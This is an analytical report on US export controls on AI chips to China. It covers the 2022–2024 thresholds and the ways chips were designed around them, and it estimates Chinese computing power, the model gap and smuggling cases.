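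The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold for calculation at a score of 4,800. To get a chip's score, an exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Including bit length puts chips of different precision on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip can work at several precisions, its highest score counts.

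The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, added up over all of a chip's links except those to its working memory. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, whereas the chip in a games console works mostly alone. According to CSIS, the White House included link speed so that the rule would cover data-centre chips but not console chips.

Nvidia's *A100 Datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The chip's score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia also advertises twice the 16-bit rate for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the rule ignores that figure. The A100 exceeded the first limit by 4 per cent and met the second exactly, so officials had evidently set the limits with this chip in mind. The newer H100 was far over both limits, with about 989.5 trillion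 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 15,832, and a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

### Factories, machines and people

The manufacturing controls set separate limits for three kinds of chip. Among logic chips, which do the calculating, they covered those with non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the surface of the silicon. In practice that meant nearly all logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (a smaller number indicates a more advanced process). The limit was 18 nanometres for DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, and 128 layers of memory cells for NAND, which stores data when the power is off.

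Some advanced machines needed a licence for any destination in China. If a plant already made chips beyond the limits, anything subject to US export rules needed a licence to go there, including older machines and spare parts. Allen of CSIS thought this would shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre production line, since such machines need regular visits and parts from their makers. The rule also restricted components for Chinese companies trying to build chipmaking equipment. Plants in China with owners from the US or allied countries might get case-by-case review.

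US export law did not reach some foreign machines, so the rules restricted Americans who helped advanced Chinese plants with them. Any "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, among others) needed a licence to ship or service such a machine for one of these plants, or to help somebody else do so.

The legal basis for restricting Americans' help with Chinese chipmaking was rather indirect. The 2018 act allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, and BIS had generally applied that power to people who knew what they were supporting. In 2022 it gave public notice that help with advanced chipmaking in China could contribute to such weapons, so Americans needed a licence to provide it even if they didn't know what the chips were for. After complaints that this was too broad, BIS in 2023 exempted clerical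 work and people who merely carry out a decision that others have approved.

### Supercomputers and foreign-made goods

A buyer could try to build a very large computer from chips below the threshold. BIS therefore also required a licence for many weaker chips and computers if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and a hall about 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling has roughly that volume. The A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so about 5,130 A100s in that space would reach 100 petaflops. A large AI training cluster could therefore count as a supercomputer, although in principle the owner could avoid this by spreading the same machines over a bigger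 building.

BIS created new foreign direct product rules for chips that meet the threshold and for supercomputers. It also extended an existing rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. These rules apply to foreign sellers that know, or have reason to know, where their products are going.

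The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with chips designed in China. A Chinese company that uses certain software under US jurisdiction to design a chip above the threshold needs a US licence to send the design out of China for manufacture. A foreign factory that works from an unlicensed design also breaks US rules. BIS justified this by citing Chinese firms that had designed chips, had them made abroad and then brought them back for military use.

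### How the A800 and H800 escaped

Nvidia had a replacement for the A100 on the Chinese market by November 2022. The A800 was essentially the same processor with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was still 4,992, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, and the A800 fell below the one for link speed.

The H800 was likewise an H100 with a slower link. Its score remained 15,832, more than three times the limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives its link speed as 300 gigabytes per second, while other accounts put it at 400. Both speeds were low enough to keep the chip outside the rules.

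Slower links make a large cluster less efficient, but engineers can divide up a training job so that the chips exchange less data, and a buyer can add more chips. *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS placed too much weight on link speed and too little on what large numbers of weaker chips could do. It also suggests that a manufacturer could sell chips with "configurable" links and let the customer speed them up later. The A800 was legal, but selling chips like that would have violated the 2022 rules, which already covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

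### The formulas of October 2023

BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and defined two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation a neural network requires. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. For an ordinary data sheet, TPP gives the same result as the 2022 score but leaves less room for argument about what counts as an "operation".

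The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. The "applicable" area, measured in square millimetres, includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Otherwise, a designer could lower a chip's calculated density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if it meets either of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more; or
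- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

Below that is a band in which a seller could export to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to respond. It covers data-centre chips with:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and sellers could use the notification procedure for faster ones. The 4,800 limit still applies on its own, and 1,600 matters only in combination with density, so *Where the Chips Fall* is not quite right to describe the change as a cut in the processing limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

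The Bureau of Industry and Security says it added density to head off future workarounds. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, under 4,800, and a customer could buy four and lose little. But each would have a quarter of the silicon, so the density would stay at about 19.4 and all four would need licences. The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip that scores exactly 4,800 on a die of about 811 square millimetres, close to the size of Nvidia's largest.

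### Five chips under two rules

Nvidia gives the die area of the A100 as 826 square millimetres and that of the H100 as 814. The A800 and H800 use the same dies. Their figures under the 2023 formulas are therefore:

- A100 and A800: TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992; density = 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04
- H100 and H800: TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832; density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

All four chips exceed 4,800, so the A800 and H800 needed licences as soon as BIS dropped link speed from the test. Both would also have failed the density test, but BIS did not need it to restrict them.

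Nvidia then designed the H20. Its published speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, on a die the size of the H100's:

- H20: TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368; density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368, which is below the 2,400 limit. Chips above 1,600 are also covered if their performance density is at least 3.2, but the H20's is 2.91. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

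| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 limits? | Licence for China under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 300–400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | No | No |

The density rule made the H20 an expensive way to deliver modest performance. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under a density of 3.2, so Nvidia had to use a die as big as the H100's to sell 15 per cent of the H100's calculating power. Nvidia could not offer much more on a single die. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids the notification band only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and lithography machines print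 at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure.

In this respect the 2023 limits worked much better than those of 2022. The A800, designed to meet the 2022 limits, had a third less link speed than the original chip but the same computing power. The H20, designed to meet the 2023 limits, lacked most of what officials had set out to restrict.

But the formulas left out memory speed. The H20 can read data from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This speed matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching data. The H20 is therefore rather good for this work, though poor for training large models. BIS had written the thresholds mainly with training in mind.

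### More countries, and an argument over the A800

The 2023 rule also covered 43 more countries, among them the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to *Where the Chips Fall*. For most of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve licence applications, but it would normally refuse if the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said that Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It restricted the subsidiaries but only asked for comments on the companies that rent out computing time.

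Officials had argued privately for months about the new performance threshold, four former officials told The Wire China. According to one person, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea. Raimondo did support extending the controls to more countries and several other restrictions.

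If that account is right, the division was much the same as in 2021 and 2022, when Commerce sided with the Treasury in doubting the policy. The experts involved evidently disagreed about the threshold's purpose. An official could understand every number in it and still want it higher, on the view that China should stay dependent on American chips.

Raimondo sounded tougher in public than her department had reportedly been in private. At a defence forum in December 2023, she warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the control threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 was roughly that kind of chip, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without controlling it. Former officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have done so.

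### Memory and machines in December 2024

The first two rules mostly limited what memory Chinese plants could make. Chinese firms could still buy finished high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad and attach it to their own AI chips. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies placed beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between the layers. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

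HBM is easier to control than most components because so few firms make it. *Where the Chips Fall* puts SK Hynix's share of the 2023 market at 53 per cent, Samsung's at 38 per cent and that of the American company Micron at 9 per cent. Huawei's best AI processors still depended on HBM from Samsung.

BIS set the limit with another density measure. A stack needs a licence if its memory bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A stack with an area of 100 square millimetres therefore reaches the limit at 200 gigabytes per second. The H100's five active stacks together supply 3.35 terabytes per second, or 670 gigabytes per second each, so stacks of that kind far exceed the limit. Covington says the control covers memory from the second generation, HBM2, onward,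 whereas CSIS says it starts with the improved version, HBM2E. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea.

The December rules on equipment were broader still. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports 24 newly controlled types of machine, three types of software tool and 140 additions to the Entity List. Several of these changes fixed weaknesses in the earlier rules.

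One weakness in the 2022 rules was that older lithography machines could still be used to make advanced chips. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well past the 2022 limit. SMIC had no access to the most advanced lithography machines, so it used an older type and built up each fine pattern in several exposures. The technique was already known, because TSMC had made its early 7-nanometre chips this way. BIS controlled more equipment in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added tools that help with multiple exposures but that factories also use for ordinary chips.

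Another weakness was that the equipment rules depended partly on where a machine was shipped from. An American equipment maker could not ship a restricted machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese plant, but *Where the Chips Fall* explains that it could legally sell the same machine from an overseas factory, provided no US person helped make, sell, install or service it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that route with two more foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced machines going anywhere in China, and the other covers a longer list of equipment for 16 Chinese organisations that BIS linked to advanced chipmaking. Both apply to a foreign machine if it contains even one chip made with American tools. For the 16 organisations, BIS told exporters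 to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign that the rule applies, because almost every chip factory uses some American equipment. Modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, so the United States in effect claimed authority over nearly all of them. It then exempted countries with comparable controls.

SMIC had also exposed a problem with rules that depend on what a factory makes. It had connected an advanced plant to one for older chips with an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. The two plants worked as one factory, but the rules treated them as separate, so a supplier could sell freely to the older one. BIS now told exporters to look out for such physical connections.

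### Maintenance or repair?

The officials had planned roughly annual updates from the start, and in 2023 BIS promised to keep reviewing any limit based on a fixed technical figure. Some revision is unavoidable, since a threshold that marks the frontier one year covers ordinary products a few years later. Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing and export policy at BIS, told The Wire China, "We did the best we could with the information we had," and added that the information then kept changing.

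That defence works fairly well for memory, which became more important as companies began running large models for millions of people. The A800 involved no new technology, so the defence doesn't apply to it. It was an existing chip with slower links, and it appeared about a month after the rule. The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so anyone reading it could have seen that a manufacturer could avoid it with a chip that failed just one.

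The slow response is harder to explain than the mistake. BIS could have stopped the A800 within days by sending Nvidia another letter like the one of August 2022, but the chip stayed legal for about a year. Part of the reason may be that the Commerce Department did not consider this a mistake, if it really did propose allowing a near-equivalent in 2023. Updating the rules annually is a strength only if officials use the updates to correct errors promptly. If they don't, the schedule mainly helps buyers work out how long they have to stock up.

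BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and its replies suggest that open consultation might have helped. Commenters pointed out that "operations" had no agreed meaning, so two companies could score the same chip differently. They also found that the rule had accidentally restricted certain computer technology for every country except Canada, and that it controlled the know-how for using a computer with a restricted chip more tightly than the know-how for using the chip itself. BIS accepted all three points and changed the text. One commenter complained that BIS did not seem ready to explain its own rule shortly after publishing it.

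Industry also had some input into the first draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that before October 2022 it consulted its technical advisory committees, which include specialists from companies. It worked with one of these committees again on the TPP formula. These consultations seem at odds with reports that the rule surprised Nvidia, but a committee can discuss how to measure a chip without learning what threshold the government will set.

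Companies readily report errors that cost them money, but they have much less reason to report a gap they can sell through. Nvidia was best placed to spot the gap that allowed the A800, and it went on to make that chip. A public comment period would still have improved the drafting, and it might have brought in independent chip specialists with no sales to protect. The objection was again stockpiling. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and parts for supercomputers. That argument is reasonable for equipment but weaker for AI chips, because the ban on the A100 and H100, though drafted in secret, was followed by a year of legal sales of close substitutes. BIS also allowed a delay itself in 2024, when it announced HBM controls on 2 December and gave exporters until 31 December to comply.

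BIS could have taken the smaller and safer step of showing the draft to a few outside engineers, bound by confidentiality, and asking them to design a chip that the rule would not cover. Nothing in the public record indicates that BIS did this.

The gaps tend to favour the industry, as Culpepper's theory predicts, but not evenly. Nvidia profited from the A800 and H800 but lost them in 2023, apparently against the wishes of the department that writes the rules. The equipment makers did better, as their route through overseas factories stayed open from October 2022 until December 2024 and drew far less attention than Nvidia's chips.

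## Did the controls limit China's computing power and its AI models?

In 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was producing chips with only a few per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies owned a small share of the world's AI chips. But China's best models were only months behind American ones. It is harder to say how much the controls contributed to these gaps, because nobody can observe what China would have bought and built without them.

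### What Huawei can make

Analysts often use Huawei to represent the whole Chinese industry. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The chips differ a lot in speed, so Epoch converted both totals into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. For an older Ascend chip that doesn't support the required 8-bit format, it compared 16-bit speeds instead. By this measure, Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

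Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls at the National Security Council, reached a similar result in December 2025 by a simpler method. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplied the performance figures in the two companies' published plans by assumed production:

- In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027.
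- The high case doubles all three numbers.
- Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increases production by half in each of the next two years.

In the high case, Huawei's computing power is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the median case, the share falls to 1 per cent by 2027.

McGuire was defending a policy he had helped to make. His median case has already proved too low, since Epoch thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches his high case. The US Commerce Department's forecast was further off. According to McGuire, it said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. But his main conclusion still holds, because even in the high case Huawei stays at or below about 5 per cent of Nvidia's level.

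### Why memory and yield hold output down

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate for one part of Huawei's supply chain, SMIC's capacity to make advanced chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put it at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all of that capacity for Ascend chips. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls.

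Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Patel and colleagues identified as the component in short supply. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at about eight stacks each. Samsung sold 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Those 7 million stacks are enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

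This is the best evidence so far for the officials' claim that advance notice lets Chinese buyers stockpile. A rule that took effect at once would have kept Huawei from getting a year's worth of memory. But it would not have stopped all the stockpiling, because the government and the press had been signalling the controls for months.

China's own memory industry can't yet fill the gap. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, gets usable HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, from only 20 to 30 per cent of its production, against about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) took these figures from a Reuters report that relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation. CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM by August 2026, according to *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced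 Memory Chips* (The Information). In late November, however, no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

Yield, the share of chips that work, also limits the processors themselves. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the chance that a die escapes them shrinks exponentially with its size:

yield = e^(−D × A)

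D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At that rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

The formula helps explain why Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is less powerful on paper than the 910C, its best chip of 2025. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent, and each wafer would hold more of them. But the 950 has only about half the H100's 8-bit speed. SMIC's actual yields are uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50 per cent for its 7-nanometre process,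 compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, and attributes much of the difference to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 was half right. Patel and colleagues expected China to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips that year and doubted that Huawei could reach a million without more foreign memory. Epoch's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000. But Epoch expects another 750,000 chips to use slower memory that China already makes in bulk, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei sells these chips for the stage when a model processes a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Epoch also expects 510,000 other chips, most of them using foreign HBM from the old stockpile, which it expects to run out during 2026.

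The shortage should ease slowly. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times because Nvidia's chips improve faster, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

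### What Chinese companies can use

Production in one year is a poor measure of the total computing power available to Chinese developers, who also have older chips, foreign chips and chips they rent abroad. Published estimates of that total differ widely because they count different things.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share had fallen over time. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

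ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include everything and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
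| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million, so China has access to about 14 per cent of it. This is compatible with Epoch's 5 per cent, because ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips alone add up to about 1.16 million, or just under 6 per cent. Many of those figures came from Epoch, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

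A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models would need and produced nearly the same total. This lends the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. A reader pointed out a speech that allows another rough check, in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

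Chinese chips are probably slower in practice than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk counts each Huawei Ascend 910C as about three-quarters of an Nvidia H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it delivered 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for a planned model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

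Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the table. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. Chinese firms seem able to use rented chips for large-scale training from a distance, though ChinaTalk suggests otherwise. Chips in a training cluster need fast connections to one another, but the developer can be on another continent. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States.

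### How far behind the models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026) assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. It then estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, using 16 sets of tests and 35 models. DeepSeek's model had about the same estimated ability as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 as for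 DeepSeek's model.

DeepSeek's own results showed its model performing as well as American models only two months older. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three public sets of mathematics problems, about the same as GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and a test on which every good model gets a nearly perfect score can't show which is better. Figures such as the 2.7 per cent performance gap in Stanford's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity, are therefore weak evidence of how many months China is behind.

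CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and might like to see a large gap. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and its figure is close to Epoch's average.

Later models were somewhat closer. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like an American model from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On cyberattack tasks it was only about four months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute also compared the cyber skills of leading closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both open-weight models it tested were Chinese. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

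In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was behind them in carrying out cyberattacks. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5.

In most measurements from 2026, the gap between the models is therefore four to eight months, which is smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train a leading model grows about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, it grows about 2.3 times in seven months, but by ChinaTalk's numbers the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China.

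The officials behind the October 2022 rules expected chip restrictions to open a gap that would widen every year. By mid-2026 the gap in model quality had not clearly widened, which counts against their theory. They could reply that loopholes in the rules delayed the effect. DeepSeek, for example, trained the base model for R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on H800 chips, which the 2022 rules did not cover.

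Another reply is that Chinese models are good partly because of American ones. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, though analysts told Fortune that distillation wasn't the only explanation for the models' quality and that Chinese laboratories had also become more efficient (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, recommend separating what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. Nobody has yet measured the two separately, but if China gets a lot from the United States, the gap in months between Chinese and American models understates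 how much the shortage of chips hurts China.

### What would China have had without the rules?

Legal sales are the firmest evidence, because American chip companies publish accounts. ChinaTalk's figures, mostly from Epoch, can be grouped by the rule in force at the time:

| Period | Main chips on legal sale | H100-equivalents sold | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 63,000 | 31,000 |
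| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 245,000 | 163,000 |

Legal sales of computing power to China rose about fivefold in the year after the first rule, which on its own makes the rule look useless. Sales then barely grew under the much better limits of October 2023. But these figures measure calculating speed, so they understate the H20, whose strength was its memory. Measured by memory speed, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure in the table.

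China's share of the world total is more informative than its purchases, because demand surged worldwide after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which makes purchases hard to compare between periods. McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had kept a 20 per cent share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have owned 4 million at the end of 2025. Epoch's figure of 5 per cent implies that they owned about 1 million.

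Four million is probably too high. Nvidia's revenue then included a lot of gaming hardware, and American cloud companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. McGuire says the American companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres and attributes the difference mainly to the chip shortage, but a company may also buy fewer chips because it has less money or expects less profit. Chinese firms have also made up some of the loss by renting computing power. The controls could plausibly have reduced China's potential computing power by a modest amount or by more than half.

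Patel and colleagues calculated that if China had enough HBM for every processor die it could produce, Huawei would make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. This estimate isolates the effect of the memory shortage, not of the controls as a whole. Without any controls, TSMC could have made Huawei's processors, and Chinese developers might not have wanted many of them. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Without the rules, Huawei might have sold fewer chips while China had more computing power.

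Chinese developers complain of shortages. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. Patel and colleagues say it also ran R1 slowly for users to save capacity. In November 2026, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Developers have an incentive to report shortages, since a shortage excuses a late or disappointing model.

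Prices are harder to fake. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. The controls don't explain all of the increase, because memory was scarce everywhere in 2026 and even Nvidia was considering chips with less memory.

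Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington agreed to allow its sale again, which is hard to reconcile with an acute shortage of computing power. McGuire thinks China was bargaining for better chips. He may be right, but a government desperate for computing power would have had much to lose by discouraging those purchases.

A better test may have begun in November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule and American developers' measures against distillation hit Chinese laboratories at about the same time (The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*). Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If the gap widens, that will be evidence that outside help had been keeping it small. But because both changes arrived together, it will be hard to tell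 how much of the effect came from the chips.

### Aims that public data cannot test

The October 2022 rule's stated aims were to hold back China's military and its surveillance of citizens. The estimates above count chips without identifying who uses them, so they do not show whether the armed forces or police have less capable systems as a result of the rule.

There is some reason to doubt that the controls limited China's weapons simulation. China had legally bought nearly 198,000 A100s before the 2022 rule, and fewer than 3 per cent of them would have been enough to build a supercomputer as the rule defined it. A national chip shortage doesn't stop the military from running simulations if it can get chips before other buyers. A shortage would matter more for military uses that need enormous computing power, such as running the best language models across a whole army, but there is no public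 record of how far China has got with those.

The economic effects are nearly as unclear. The rule had no stated economic purpose, but Sullivan called for a lead in technologies with obvious commercial value. Patel and colleagues argue that slow service has held back the use of AI in China. They may be right, but they do not estimate the lost output. It is also impossible to tell from the chip counts whether American companies gained more from weaker Chinese competitors than they lost in sales to China.

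ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a better, secret estimate of China's computing power. Without one, officials can only guess whether their policy is working. Even if they have one, the public and the companies that bear the policy's cost must rely on guesses that differ by a factor of two or three.

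## How did controlled chips reach China anyway?

Chinese organisations obtained or used controlled chips in four main ways. Smugglers moved finished chips into China through third countries, and Huawei used an intermediary to have TSMC make processors for it. Both routes broke US law. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. Their foreign subsidiaries may have bought chips between May 2025 and May 2026, and American officials disagree about whether that was legal.

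Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, and more inspectors and prosecutors might reduce it. Enforcement could not have stopped legal purchases, because the fault there lies in the rule.

### The cases in court

Between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors brought four cases against eleven people in total, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Prosecutors allege much the same method each time: a front company buys the chips, its paperwork hides the real customer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the chips on to China. A violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

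The cases differ enormously in size:

- Janford Realtor, a Tampa company with the name of an estate agency, allegedly exported 400 A100 chips and received $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s.
- Hao Global, a shell company in Texas, exported or tried to export chips worth $160 million.
- Employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million worth on to China.
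- Earthmade Computer, a California reseller, allegedly smuggled servers worth $300 million.

Dennis adds these up to $974 million. The total is rough because it counts payments in one case and goods in the others, and some of the goods may never have arrived.

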